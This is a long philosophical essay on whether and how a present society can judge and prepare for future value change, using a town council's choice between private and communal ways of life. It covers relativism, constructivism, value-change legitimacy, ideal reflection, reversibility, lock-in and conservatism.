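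Street defends a form of constructivism, which holds that people have reason to do whatever follows from their own values together with the facts, though they can be wrong about what follows. The woman who valued chastity only because sex so often led to unwanted pregnancy would be mistaken if she still condemned her granddaughters for being unchaste once they had the pill, but the woman who thought chastity good in itself might not be mistaken in condemning them.

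Street accepts that this has uncomfortable results. She discusses an imaginary, perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. On her view, he has reason to torture them, though everyone else has reason to stop him. Similarly, the great-grandchildren who enjoy humiliating strangers might not be mistaken, but the council would still have its own reasons not to build them a square.

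Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. If she is right, the humiliation is wrong from every standpoint. But her argument might not help the council choose between its two towns, because the residents of both would say that they respect humanity, whether they show it by knocking, as in the Guarded future, or by coming in without knocking, as in the Open future.

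### Ways of life that nobody could take up

Williams rejected the simple forms of relativism but thought there was some truth in it. He called his own version the relativism of distance and set it out in *The Truth in Relativism* in the 1970s and again in his 1985 book.

Williams begins with people who meet another culture and can't simply set aside their own values. Visitors from a society without human sacrifice may be horrified to see one. They needn't have misunderstood the ritual, since they can see that somebody is deliberately killing a captive. But Williams thinks that people who understand why values vary, and who don't believe that values are objective, should do more than insist that everyone else is wrong.

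He therefore distinguishes between real and notional confrontations. Two outlooks are in real confrontation if both are real options for the same group of people. An outlook is a real option for a group if they already hold it or could live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves. A confrontation is notional if people know about both outlooks but at least one isn't a real option. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, however much they admire that life. Options can also be one-way, since members of some traditional societies could take up modern life but modern people could not take up theirs.

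According to Williams, words like "good" and "wrong" are out of place in a notional confrontation, and people make no judgement. He thinks ethics differs from science in this respect. Modern chemists couldn't go back to believing in phlogiston either, but they can still say the theory is false. Williams suggests that justice may be an exception, because modern ideas of justice partly descend from older ones, which still have some claim on people now.

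In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker objects that this test rules out far too many judgements. People today couldn't sincerely adopt Victorian attitudes to women and rank, but Williams never meant to stop anyone from criticising the Victorians. He also says that all confrontations between living cultures are now real, though Fricker doubts that a group of Western liberals could authentically live by the outlook of a Yemeni village. More fundamentally, she sees no reason why people must be able to adopt an outlook before they may judge it.

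Her last objection seems right. A councillor might discover that she could never get used to open doors, but she would learn more about herself than about whether the Open future is good. Williams's distinction is more convincing as a warning that people often judge distant ways of life without understanding them.

### Standing back from the future

Williams considers the future a unique case. People can be in a purely notional confrontation with the values of a future society and still bear some responsibility for them, because they can try, or refuse to try, to "seal" their own values into later generations. He thinks that anyone who tried would need to be confident in those values and convinced that they were objective, a conviction he regards as misguided. He concludes that anyone without that conviction has reason not to try to shape the future, just as people have reason not to judge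 the past.

He thinks we should leave later generations the resources for an adequate life, pass on what we take to be our knowledge, and maintain free inquiry and the habit of reflection. He also thinks we have reason to pass on more of our values to our own children, since wanting to do that is part of having values. But if new developments gave us more influence over the outlook of distant generations, he thinks we would do better not to use it.

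The council's confrontation with the Open future may be real rather than notional. Williams says that an outlook can become a real option if people can change their situation, and the council can change the town. If adults on a trial street could take up the new way of life without fooling themselves, the confrontation would be real, and the council could call the Open future good or bad in the ordinary way. If only people who had grown up with that way of life could live it, then on Williams's view the council should not judge it. The council would still have to build one of the two towns, without being able to rank them.

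His advice to stand back is easiest to follow when somebody proposes to fix values on purpose. The council can refuse to pass a law that forbids anyone from ever removing a lock. But it can't avoid all influence on its descendants, because children will learn different things in each town. Williams admits that his own proposal has a version of this problem, because passing on free inquiry favours some forms of life over others. If people in the Open future could never read anything or voice a doubt without their neighbours knowing, the council might reject that town for the sake of free inquiry. That could be a good reason, but it would come from a value the council already holds.

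Judging the past is also a poor model for judging the future. Fricker suggests that Williams may have seen moral appraisal mainly as part of our practical dealings with other people. Nobody today has such dealings with a samurai, so calling him wicked may serve little purpose. The council's decision will shape its descendants' lives, which gives it a reason to judge the Open future even if no living person could be at home there.

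### Do the two sides disagree at all?

Realists may have been too quick to assume that moral truths give only one answer. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund asked what would follow if communities guided their lives by different normative concepts, such as different versions of "ought", "right" and "reason". Eklund restates the problem in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). One community uses our concept *ought*. Another uses a concept he writes as *ought\**, which plays the same part in their lives, perhaps by settling what they do and whom they criticise, but applies to different actions. Each community could know all the truths it states in its own terms without believing anything false.

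If the council says that it ought to build the Guarded future, and people in the Open future say that they ought\* to build theirs, both statements could be true, since they are about different things. The council might add that people have reason to do what they ought to do. The others would reply that people have reason\* to do what they ought\* to do. Tristram McPherson, who reviewed the book, illustrates the problem by imagining a Bad Guy whose conduct perfectly fits his own community's concepts. If we criticise him in our terms, he can criticise us in his, and neither side says anything untrue. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", borrowing McPherson's phrase.

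So in one sense the two sides don't disagree, because neither denies what the other asserts. But they still want the council to do different things, and it can't build a town whose doors are both locked and open. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, describes two communities, one whose concept favours killing one person to save five and one whose concept favours letting the five die. He points out that they still disagree in action, and that for practical purposes they might as well disagree about whether they ought to kill the one.

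Eklund thinks the symmetry is no problem for "mere" realists, who claim only that there are objective facts about what people ought to do. They can accept that there are also objective facts about what people ought\* to do. But it is a problem for "ardent" realists, who think that reality itself favours some actions over others. An ardent realist might argue that any concept with the role of *ought* must apply to the same actions, so that one side is wrong after all. Eklund doubts this, partly because, on several leading theories, what a word refers to depends on more than its role, such as what causes people to use it. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that ardent realists can meet the challenge without this claim about concepts.

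Eklund is inclined to think there may be no further question about which concepts are the right ones. If so, the council could open the envelope, find one true answer about what it ought to do and another about what it ought\* to do, and still have to choose which to act on.

### Is later rejection evidence against a value?

If the council can't find out directly whether its values are sound, it might look for indirect evidence. Suppose a councillor is 70% confident that privacy is a sound value, then learns from a perfect forecast that her great-grandchildren will reject it. Whether she should become less confident depends on whether they were more likely to reject it if it was unsound than if it was sound.

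Say she puts these probabilities at 0.4 and 0.8. In 100 cases like hers, the value would be sound in 70, and later people would reject it in 28 of those. It would be unsound in 30, and they would reject it in 24. So they would reject it in 52 cases altogether, and it would be sound in 28 of the 52. By Bayes' theorem:

P(sound | rejected) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54

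Her confidence should fall from 0.7 to about 0.54. She should take the rejection seriously, but she would still think privacy is more likely to be sound than not. With other probabilities, the same news could leave her confidence unchanged or raise it.

| What she thinks of later people | Chance of rejection if sound | Chance of rejection if unsound | Her confidence after learning of the rejection |
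|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to correct mistakes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| Their upbringing decides what they value | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| They tend to lose sound values | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.82 |

Merely suspecting that people will reject privacy shouldn't change her mind. On the first row's figures, she already gives rejection a probability of 0.52. If people kept valuing privacy instead, her confidence should rise to 0.875. Her confidence levels after the two outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, average 0.7, which is where she started.

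The second row fits the Open future best. The town would teach its children not to value privacy whether or not privacy is sound, so the council can learn nothing from their rejection of it. The council would learn more if people in the Guarded future, who had grown up with locked doors, came to reject privacy anyway. If their grandchildren independently rejected it too, her confidence would fall further, to about 0.37 using the first row's figures. But if the grandchildren had simply copied their parents, the second rejection would not change her confidence.

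If a slave owner in 1750 had learned that his descendants would condemn slavery, we would say he should have used something like the first row, since many of them would have read what former slaves wrote and heard the arguments against slavery. But he might have used the third row, because he thought his descendants would grow soft. To correct him, we would have to rely on our own view of what makes people judge well, which he might not share. So after a deep change, the two sides may disagree about the probabilities as well as the value.

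The probabilities also depend on what "sound" means. On Lewis's view, future people's rejection of privacy would be good evidence if they could vividly imagine both ways of life, and poor evidence if they could no longer imagine being alone. On Street's view, it would matter whether they had started from values like the councillor's and drawn conclusions she had missed. If they had started from other values, she might learn little about her own values from their conclusions.

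### One moral endpoint or several

Later people's verdicts would be more useful to the council if everyone who reflected long enough ended up with the same values. The online essay *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* defines a moral endpoint as a point from which no further progress is possible, judged by the values held at that point. Its author thinks reality rules out some positions, because people abandon policies that fail. The essay's example is the Chinese government advising Cuba to introduce market reforms. If facts settled enough questions this way, all societies might end up with much the same values.

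But people might also want different things even when they agree on the facts. In the essay's example from Chinese philosophy, someone who thinks that people are naturally bad can coherently value Confucian rites as a way to improve them, while someone who thinks that people are naturally good can coherently do without the rites. Science might show who is right about human nature. But a person who prizes self-expression above all would be unlikely to become a Confucian, and one who prizes perfection would be unlikely to give up the rites. If an extremely intelligent follower of each view could examine it fully and decide to keep it, there would be more than one endpoint.

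The author also expects an "empty" endpoint, for people who care only about reducing suffering and conclude that life shouldn't exist at all. Others could conclude without contradiction that the joys of life outweigh its sorrows. A commenter replied that what we call progress is mostly adaptation to material circumstances, so there could be countless endpoints. The commenter also doubted that people would ever run out of new things to want.

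By this definition, an endpoint is good only by its own standards. The Open and Guarded futures could both be endpoints if their residents thought about their values for centuries and saw nothing to improve. The council would then face the same difficulty as before, because each town's residents would approve of their own values.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes the possibilities more formally, for an artificial intelligence that can revise its own goals and so follows a path through the space of all possible goals. On a strong form of moral realism, the path always ends at the goal that true morality prescribes. On the opposite view, it could end almost anywhere. There might also be a limited number of end points, or none. If there were several, the end point would depend on the starting point, so designers would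 have to find out which end points were better and start the system on a path towards one of those. The council would face the same task with its town, and it would again need a standard for judging which end points were better.

Even if everyone eventually agreed, that might not show they had found the truth. Williams imagines Martians who threaten to destroy the Earth unless humans adopt a single form of ethical life. People might do so within a couple of generations, but only because of the threat. He thinks agreement could give ethics an objective basis only if it developed without coercion, under free institutions that allow some variety in how people live. If every child in the Open future came to value being known because no other way of life was allowed, their agreement would show only that the town had taught them thoroughly.

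Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), is more optimistic about where societies are heading, though he is not a moral realist. He argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, because institutions store what people learn and pass it on, but he denies that all societies must reach one perfect end point. He also rejects the argument that the discovery of moral facts best explains growing moral agreement. In his view, cultures have always shared their basic values, so there was never enough disagreement for people to converge from. This is compatible with the survey evidence that countries have moved apart on obedience and homosexuality, because people who share basic values can still differ on such questions. The types of progress he discusses include gains in well-being and in liberty, so the council could accept his theory and still not know whether a town with more care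 and less freedom would be an improvement.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether people will aim at the best futures. They start from their earlier claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They warn that this alone does not make such a future very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. In a summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill asks how far moral agreement will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational", and concludes that people are very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default.

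These three conditions are separate, and moral realism by itself guarantees none of them. A moral truth could exist that few people ever found, or that everybody knew but nobody cared to act on. Engineers also had an advantage that the council lacks, because when an early aeroplane crashed, its designers and their rivals could agree that it had failed.

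## What can guide choices while the question stays open?

The town needs houses, so the council can't wait until everyone agrees on what failure would look like. But it can look for rules that narrow the choice without settling which values are right. One suggestion is to judge how people come to hold their values, whatever those values are.

### Judging how values change

Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* (2023), a series of essays about AI systems that could influence what people value. She wants designers to avoid both changing people's values illegitimately and preventing legitimate changes. She calls a change legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way. The new values may still be bad, just as a government can win a fair election and then govern badly.

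Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting them, and becomes obsessed within a few weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between. She judges each case mainly by how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

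Philip Kitcher is more concerned with how a whole society should revise its morality. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), he treats morality as a way of solving the problems of living together. He thinks moral inquiry starts when somebody complains that the present arrangement harms them. Everyone affected should then join the discussion, rely on the best available information and try to understand what the others want, until they find an outcome they can all live with. Kitcher measures progress by the problems people solve, so they don't need to agree on a final goal.

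Ammann and Kitcher suggest four tests for the council: whether people have good information, whether everyone affected has a say, whether anyone is coercing or deceiving them, and whether they can reconsider later. These tests settle some questions about how to build either town. The council must not prepare children for the Open future by hiding from them that people once lived behind locked doors. It also must not permanently ban the removal of locks, because that would prevent a legitimate change.

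Kitcher's method could also improve the plans. Suppose an old man in the present town falls in his kitchen and lies there for two days, and his daughter complains to the council. After hearing from people who live alone, the council draws up a Bell plan. Doors still lock, but every house has a bell that calls a paid visitor, who also knocks if nobody has opened the curtains by noon. This plan addresses the complaint without anyone having to describe a perfect town.

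The tests are harder to apply to children, and Ammann says she still wants to try her account on parenting and education. Children in both towns grow up with values they didn't choose, but that can't be enough to discredit those values, any more than it discredits a taste for redwoods. A weaker test would depend on what people can do once they have grown up, such as read about other ways of life, move away or live differently from their neighbours.

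The two towns differ on this weaker test. Someone in the Guarded future who wants to live openly can unlock her door, but she can't have constant mutual care unless her neighbours join in. Someone in the Open future could have privacy without anyone joining her, if the others let her, but the town's way of life depends on nobody shutting the others out. The council could therefore require the Guarded future to let whole streets live openly, and the Open future to let residents fit locks. It would be harder to tell whether a resident was really free to use her lock if her neighbours all wept when she bought it.

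A change can also fail these tests and still be good. Slavery in the United States ended through a civil war, and many slaveholders gave it up only because they lost. The coercion test, applied only to the slaveholders, would count against that change. But slavery was itself coercion, and slaves had no say in it, so applying the tests to slavery as well gives a strong reason to welcome its end. Ammann accepts that legitimacy sometimes rules out good results. For example, she would normally refuse to press a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

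### Ideal reflection and its many versions

The tests may seem to matter because people judge better when they are informed and free. If so, one could ask what people would value if they were perfectly informed and free. Lewis's account is one version of this idea: something is a value if people would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Other versions add complete information, freedom from bias, or thousands of years of argument. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had tended to favour a view of this kind, objected that people can specify ideal reflection in many ways, and that these may lead to different values.

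Even with complete information, people may not all reach the same answer. The order in which they learn the facts may affect their values, as the order in which they meet friends does in ordinary life. Suppose one councillor spends a year on an open street and then reads a history of police informers, while another reads the history first. They end up with the same information, but the first might see the informers as a corruption of something she has learned to love, while the second might see informers all over the street.

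Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She fears that it would brainwash her, though after reading it she would say that it had helped her see the truth. She needs a way to tell insight from manipulation to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. One suggestion is to distrust any influence that could have persuaded her of anything, but people's love for their home town would fail this test, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there.

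She might choose the procedure by her present preferences. But these may conflict, and if she chose a bad procedure she couldn't find out, because she would be using it to judge everything else. She might instead use the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, but she would first need to know which reflection was ideal. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Many procedures would also lead the people who used them to approve of them. A successful brainwasher, for example, could teach his victims that brainwashing is how people learn the truth.

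It is also unclear when to stop reflecting. Suppose ten copies of a councillor think about the two towns for a thousand years, and another ten check every step. She could still wonder whether a hundred copies would have found a mistake. Scientists might say that further checks bring them closer to an independent truth. But on the view Carlsmith is criticising, the result of the reflection makes something valuable for her, so there is no independent truth she could use to judge which procedure is best.

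He allows that different procedures might agree, fully or in part. For example, few versions of anyone's ideal self would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But he concludes that people have to choose how far to trust each imagined adviser, and that no adviser can make that choice for them.

One reader of his essay suggested improving the conditions in small steps, each of which approves the next. This is sensible for early steps, such as making sure the council doesn't vote at midnight or before its members have visited the trial street. Later steps are riskier, because they could add up to the kind of value drift that led the town to remove its locks one by one. Another reader pointed out that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to a procedure they don't understand. A councillor torn between privacy and care might gladly trust her wiser self, but if she is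 already sure that privacy matters, she could be giving up something she was right to defend.

### Would everyone accept the tests?

The four tests also express values, and people in the Open future might reject some of them. They might think it is neglect to leave a young woman to work out her values by herself. The council would call it pressure if twenty neighbours sat up all night with her until she stopped wanting a lock, but people in the Open future would see it as keeping her company.

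The test of including everyone affected has changed over time. A council in 1800 could have claimed to consult the whole town without asking a single woman. After women objected to being excluded, people corrected the test through a process much like the one Kitcher describes. This is some evidence that the tests can improve through use, although anyone who thinks the change was an improvement already accepts that those affected should have a say.

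A defender of the tests could point out that anyone who argues against them is offering reasons and hoping to be understood correctly, and so can't easily object to good information or honesty. This reply is fairly convincing about deception, which people in the Open future would probably dislike even more than the council does. It is less convincing about pressure, because someone can wear a tired person down by giving honest reasons for hours.

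So the tests are most useful when both sides accept them. They can rule out propaganda in the schools, secret experiments on residents and a permanent ban on reconsidering. But they can't show that values formed without these are good, since Daniel could have come to love bullfighting just as carefully.

### Preparing for changes that could really happen

The council can't control all later changes in values, so it also has to decide how to respond to the prospect of them. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), by the philosophers Danaher and Hopster, lists eight responses without defending any as correct. It compares them by how certain people are about the coming change, whether a response concerns action or belief, and how much it depends on assumptions about ethics and metaethics.

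Each of these distinctions matters to the council. A councillor who is certain that nobody will want thick walls in sixty years might refuse to pay for them, while one with only a suspicion might pay for movable walls. If the council becomes less confident that privacy is a sound value, its beliefs have changed, but it still has to decide what to build. A realist might treat a future revolution as evidence about moral truth, which a relativist has no reason to do.

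The council can't prepare for every imaginable value system. Danaher mentions a world in which people value only the pleasure of scratching their knees. Hopster would leave this world out because no known mechanism or precedent supports it. He wants researchers to consider what could develop from the world as it is now, so the list of realistic possibilities changes over time. As an example of a subject losing its moral importance, he says that people in England strongly condemned illegitimate birth until the early twentieth century, and that it now arguably has none.

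Given such precedents, privacy could realistically lose much of its importance, but a realistic change is not necessarily a good one. Crowds once enjoyed public hangings, so the great-grandchildren who humiliate strangers are also a realistic possibility. The council can use Hopster's restriction to decide which values to prepare for, but it would need some other reason to promote them.

Hopster's advice to start with the most harmful changes comes from climate research, where even an improbable danger can deserve attention. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, considered it highly unlikely that the Atlantic Gulf Stream would collapse this century. Hopster thinks planners should probably still treat a collapse as a realistic possibility, and its effects would be severe. Some climate researchers therefore write "storylines",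 which describe how several dangers could combine without assigning a probability to the combination.

The council could write a similar storyline for the Open future. In it, a later government comes to despise people with a certain illness and finds that the town has recorded everyone's medical history in one office. The Nazis did something similar in the occupied Netherlands, where they used a population register that recorded people's religion to find Jews. People in the Open future would also want to prevent this, because they share their troubles to get help. The storyline gives both sides a good reason not to keep a central file, though it doesn't show that people in the Open future should keep secrets from each other.

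### Dropping a plan that loses by every standard

The decision about the file doesn't depend on how much weight people give to privacy and care. The council can look for other decisions of this kind, and can start by rejecting harms that nearly all plausible value systems condemn. Like the argument from basic needs, this rules out poisoned wells but doesn't settle the choice between the towns. It also rules out the square for humiliating strangers, unless the council counts value systems that give the strangers no standing. The council has to decide which value systems are plausible, and people whose systems it leaves out may object.

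Comparing all the plans by each set of values may settle more. Suppose both sides score the Bell plan 7 for privacy and 6 for care.

| Plan | Privacy | Care | Total with present weights | Total with Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded future | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Bell plan | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Open future | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

The Bell plan beats the Guarded future with either set of weights, so the council can drop the Guarded future in its original form. The same holds whenever the weight of privacy is below 2/3. This comparison doesn't require a common scale for the two sides' ratings, because each side compares plans only by its own ratings. The council must still choose between the Bell plan and the Open future, and their ranking reverses when the weight of privacy falls below 0.375.

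The Bell plan also avoids a veto from either side, because it scores above the council's minimum of 3 for privacy and the Open people's minimum of 5 for care. Each of the original towns fails to meet one of these minimums.

This result depends on scores that make the compromise unusually good. If bells and visitors raised care only from 4 to 4.5, while privacy still fell to 7, the Guarded future would win with present weights and the Bell plan would win with Open weights. A value the council has no word for could also change the comparison. The Guarded future and the Bell plan would probably offer similar amounts of "being known", since both have locked doors, but people in the Open future might find a paid visitor more insulting than no visitor.

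### Buildings that people can change

If the council can't rank the remaining plans, it could build something that later residents can alter. Van de Poel recommends this approach for technology because some value changes are hard to anticipate. He says designers should monitor a technology's effects and make it more flexible and adjustable. He sees this as a complement to forecasting, since even an uncertain forecast can suggest which parts people may want to change.

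In the town, builders could put thick partitions on frames that residents can take down, and make every doorway able to hold a lock. Adaptability matters more for things that last longer. Van de Poel cites the psychologist Geert Hofstede's view that cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change without an extreme event, though some studies have measured faster change. A house may last that long, so movable walls could be worth paying for, whereas a garden bench will rot before then.

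Some choices are easier to reverse than others. The town can put a lock back on a door in an afternoon, but it can't make neighbours forget what they read in someone's medical records. An undecided council therefore has reason to try open doors before open records, and to begin with one street. This tells the council what to try first, but not where the town should end up.

A choice can also be reversible in principle even if nobody would want to reverse it. A century from now, every doorway in the Open future might still take a lock, but people who regarded locks as cruel would never fit one. To keep the choice more fully open, the town would have to preserve some knowledge of the alternative, for example by keeping one private street or having its schools assign novels in which people are happily alone.

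The council could also require a vote on whether to keep the Open future, but the result could depend on the date, since residents' values would shift as they lived there. Two votes, say after twenty and forty years, would give the council's successors a fairer record of what happened, unless the first vote had already required them to rebuild the town.

### Avoiding value lock-in

Value lock-in is the most serious kind of irreversibility for this subject. It occurs when one value system becomes so entrenched that later revision is very unlikely. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. He discusses ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Qin dynasty unified the country and suppressed its rivals' ideas. The Qin lasted only about fifteen years, but the Han dynasty later adopted Confucianism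 as its official doctrine, and Confucianism remained influential for roughly two thousand years.

Lock-in is a matter of degree. If each generation has a 20% chance of revising the town's values, the chance that none of ten generations revises them is about 11%. If each has only a 1% chance, it is about 90%. Both force and habit can lower the chance of revision. In the Open future, it might fall to 1% without any law against dissent, because a resident who began to doubt the town's values would have nowhere private to discuss them.

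MacAskill's case against lock-in relies partly on the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without particular campaigners. If abolition depended on so few people, a society that fixed its values too early could easily have kept slavery. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that he plays down other opponents of slavery and ignores influential philosophers such as James Beattie, Joseph Priestley and Adam Smith. If the post is right, abolition may have had more independent support, and been less of an accident, than he suggests. Even so, an effective ban on criticising slavery would have silenced these philosophers as well as the Quaker campaigners.

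In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, one of the *Better Futures* essays that Forethought published in 2025, MacAskill argues that some decisions made this century could have extremely long-lasting effects, partly because advanced AI could help rulers or institutions enforce their aims without relying on people who might change their minds. The town council has no such power, but if someone offered it a machine that would enforce its rules about doors forever, the case against lock-in would give it a good reason to refuse.

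MacAskill wants a society that keeps exploring moral ideas through free speech and experiments with different ways of living. He admits this is paradoxical, because a society may have to lock in some rules to prevent a more complete lock-in. For example, free speech won't last long if any majority can abolish it. So the council has to decide which rules to entrench. People in the Open future might choose different ones, and might think that nobody can explore moral ideas honestly when some rules can't be changed.

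### What openness costs

Adaptable buildings cost money, and delay can do harm, since people who need care may lie ill at home while the council runs its trials. Leaving a choice open also lets later people choose badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about whether people will converge on good values strengthen this objection, because keeping choices open is more attractive if people tend to learn from their mistakes.

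Suppose one of the two original towns really is better. The council gives it a value of 10 and the other town 0, and is 60% confident that the better one is the Guarded future. If the council builds the Guarded future permanently, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. It could instead spend the equivalent of 1 point on an adaptable town and let the next generation choose. If r is the chance that they choose the better town, and we ignore the years before they choose, the expected value is:

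V = 10r − 1

V is higher than 6 only if r is above 0.7. If the next generation is just as reliable as the council, the town loses 1 point and gains nothing. If the adaptable town shapes the next generation's values, so that their choice is no better than a coin toss, V is only 4. On these grounds, the council should give up that point for openness only if it expects later people to judge noticeably better than it does.

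If one town can be better than the other only by somebody's standards, r has no clear meaning. The council could still want an adaptable town, either because it thinks it fair to let later people live by their own values or because it wants to spare them the expense of pulling down thick walls. The fairness argument is weaker if the town produced those values, for the same reason that manufactured approval is weak evidence.

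Openness can also endanger values that people have good reason to protect. Germany's constitution, adopted in 1949, forbids any amendment that would affect its principle of human dignity. The Germans who wrote this clause had just seen what a government without such limits could do, yet a defender of complete openness would have to regret it. The council could likewise entrench a ban on humiliating strangers and leave the rules about doors open to revision. This division seems reasonable, because humiliating strangers is wrong under nearly all plausible value systems, while the council may be wrong about doors. The council can't be sure of this, though, because a town that had entrenched its mistakes would find its own division reasonable too.

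### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for being slow to replace things. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Someone who would trade any painting for a slightly better one cares about the amount of beauty in the world, but does not seem to value the paintings themselves.

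Cohen also thought that people can value a thing because of their history with it. He had used the same eraser for decades and would have hated to lose it, even if someone had given him another of exactly the same shape and colour. He did not want to conserve injustice, which he thought had no value, and he did not claim that people should always keep valuable things.

Cohen's argument can matter when the council prefers another town by a small margin. For example, under present weights, the Open future with private letters and medical records scored only 0.2 higher than the original Guarded future. If the Guarded future would preserve the town's present streets and customs, Cohen's argument gives the council a reason to choose it despite its lower score. The Bell plan also fits the argument, because it adds to the existing houses and destroys very little.

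Such a preference may be just a bias. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for cases in which people oppose both increasing and decreasing something. If a councillor rejects both a town with slightly more privacy and one with slightly less, she should explain why the present amount is best. Cohen's defender can answer that the councillor values the town she has without thinking its amount of privacy is best, and that a possible town, however good, can't be lost because it doesn't exist yet.

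This answer works only if the existing way of life is valuable, which people on the other side may deny. They could say that a town of locked doors is a form of neglect, and no more worth preserving than any other. The argument would also support the other side once the council had acted. After a century of the Open future, its residents could point to the friendships and customs that had grown up around its unlocked doors, and use Cohen's reasoning to refuse a Guarded future they thought slightly better.
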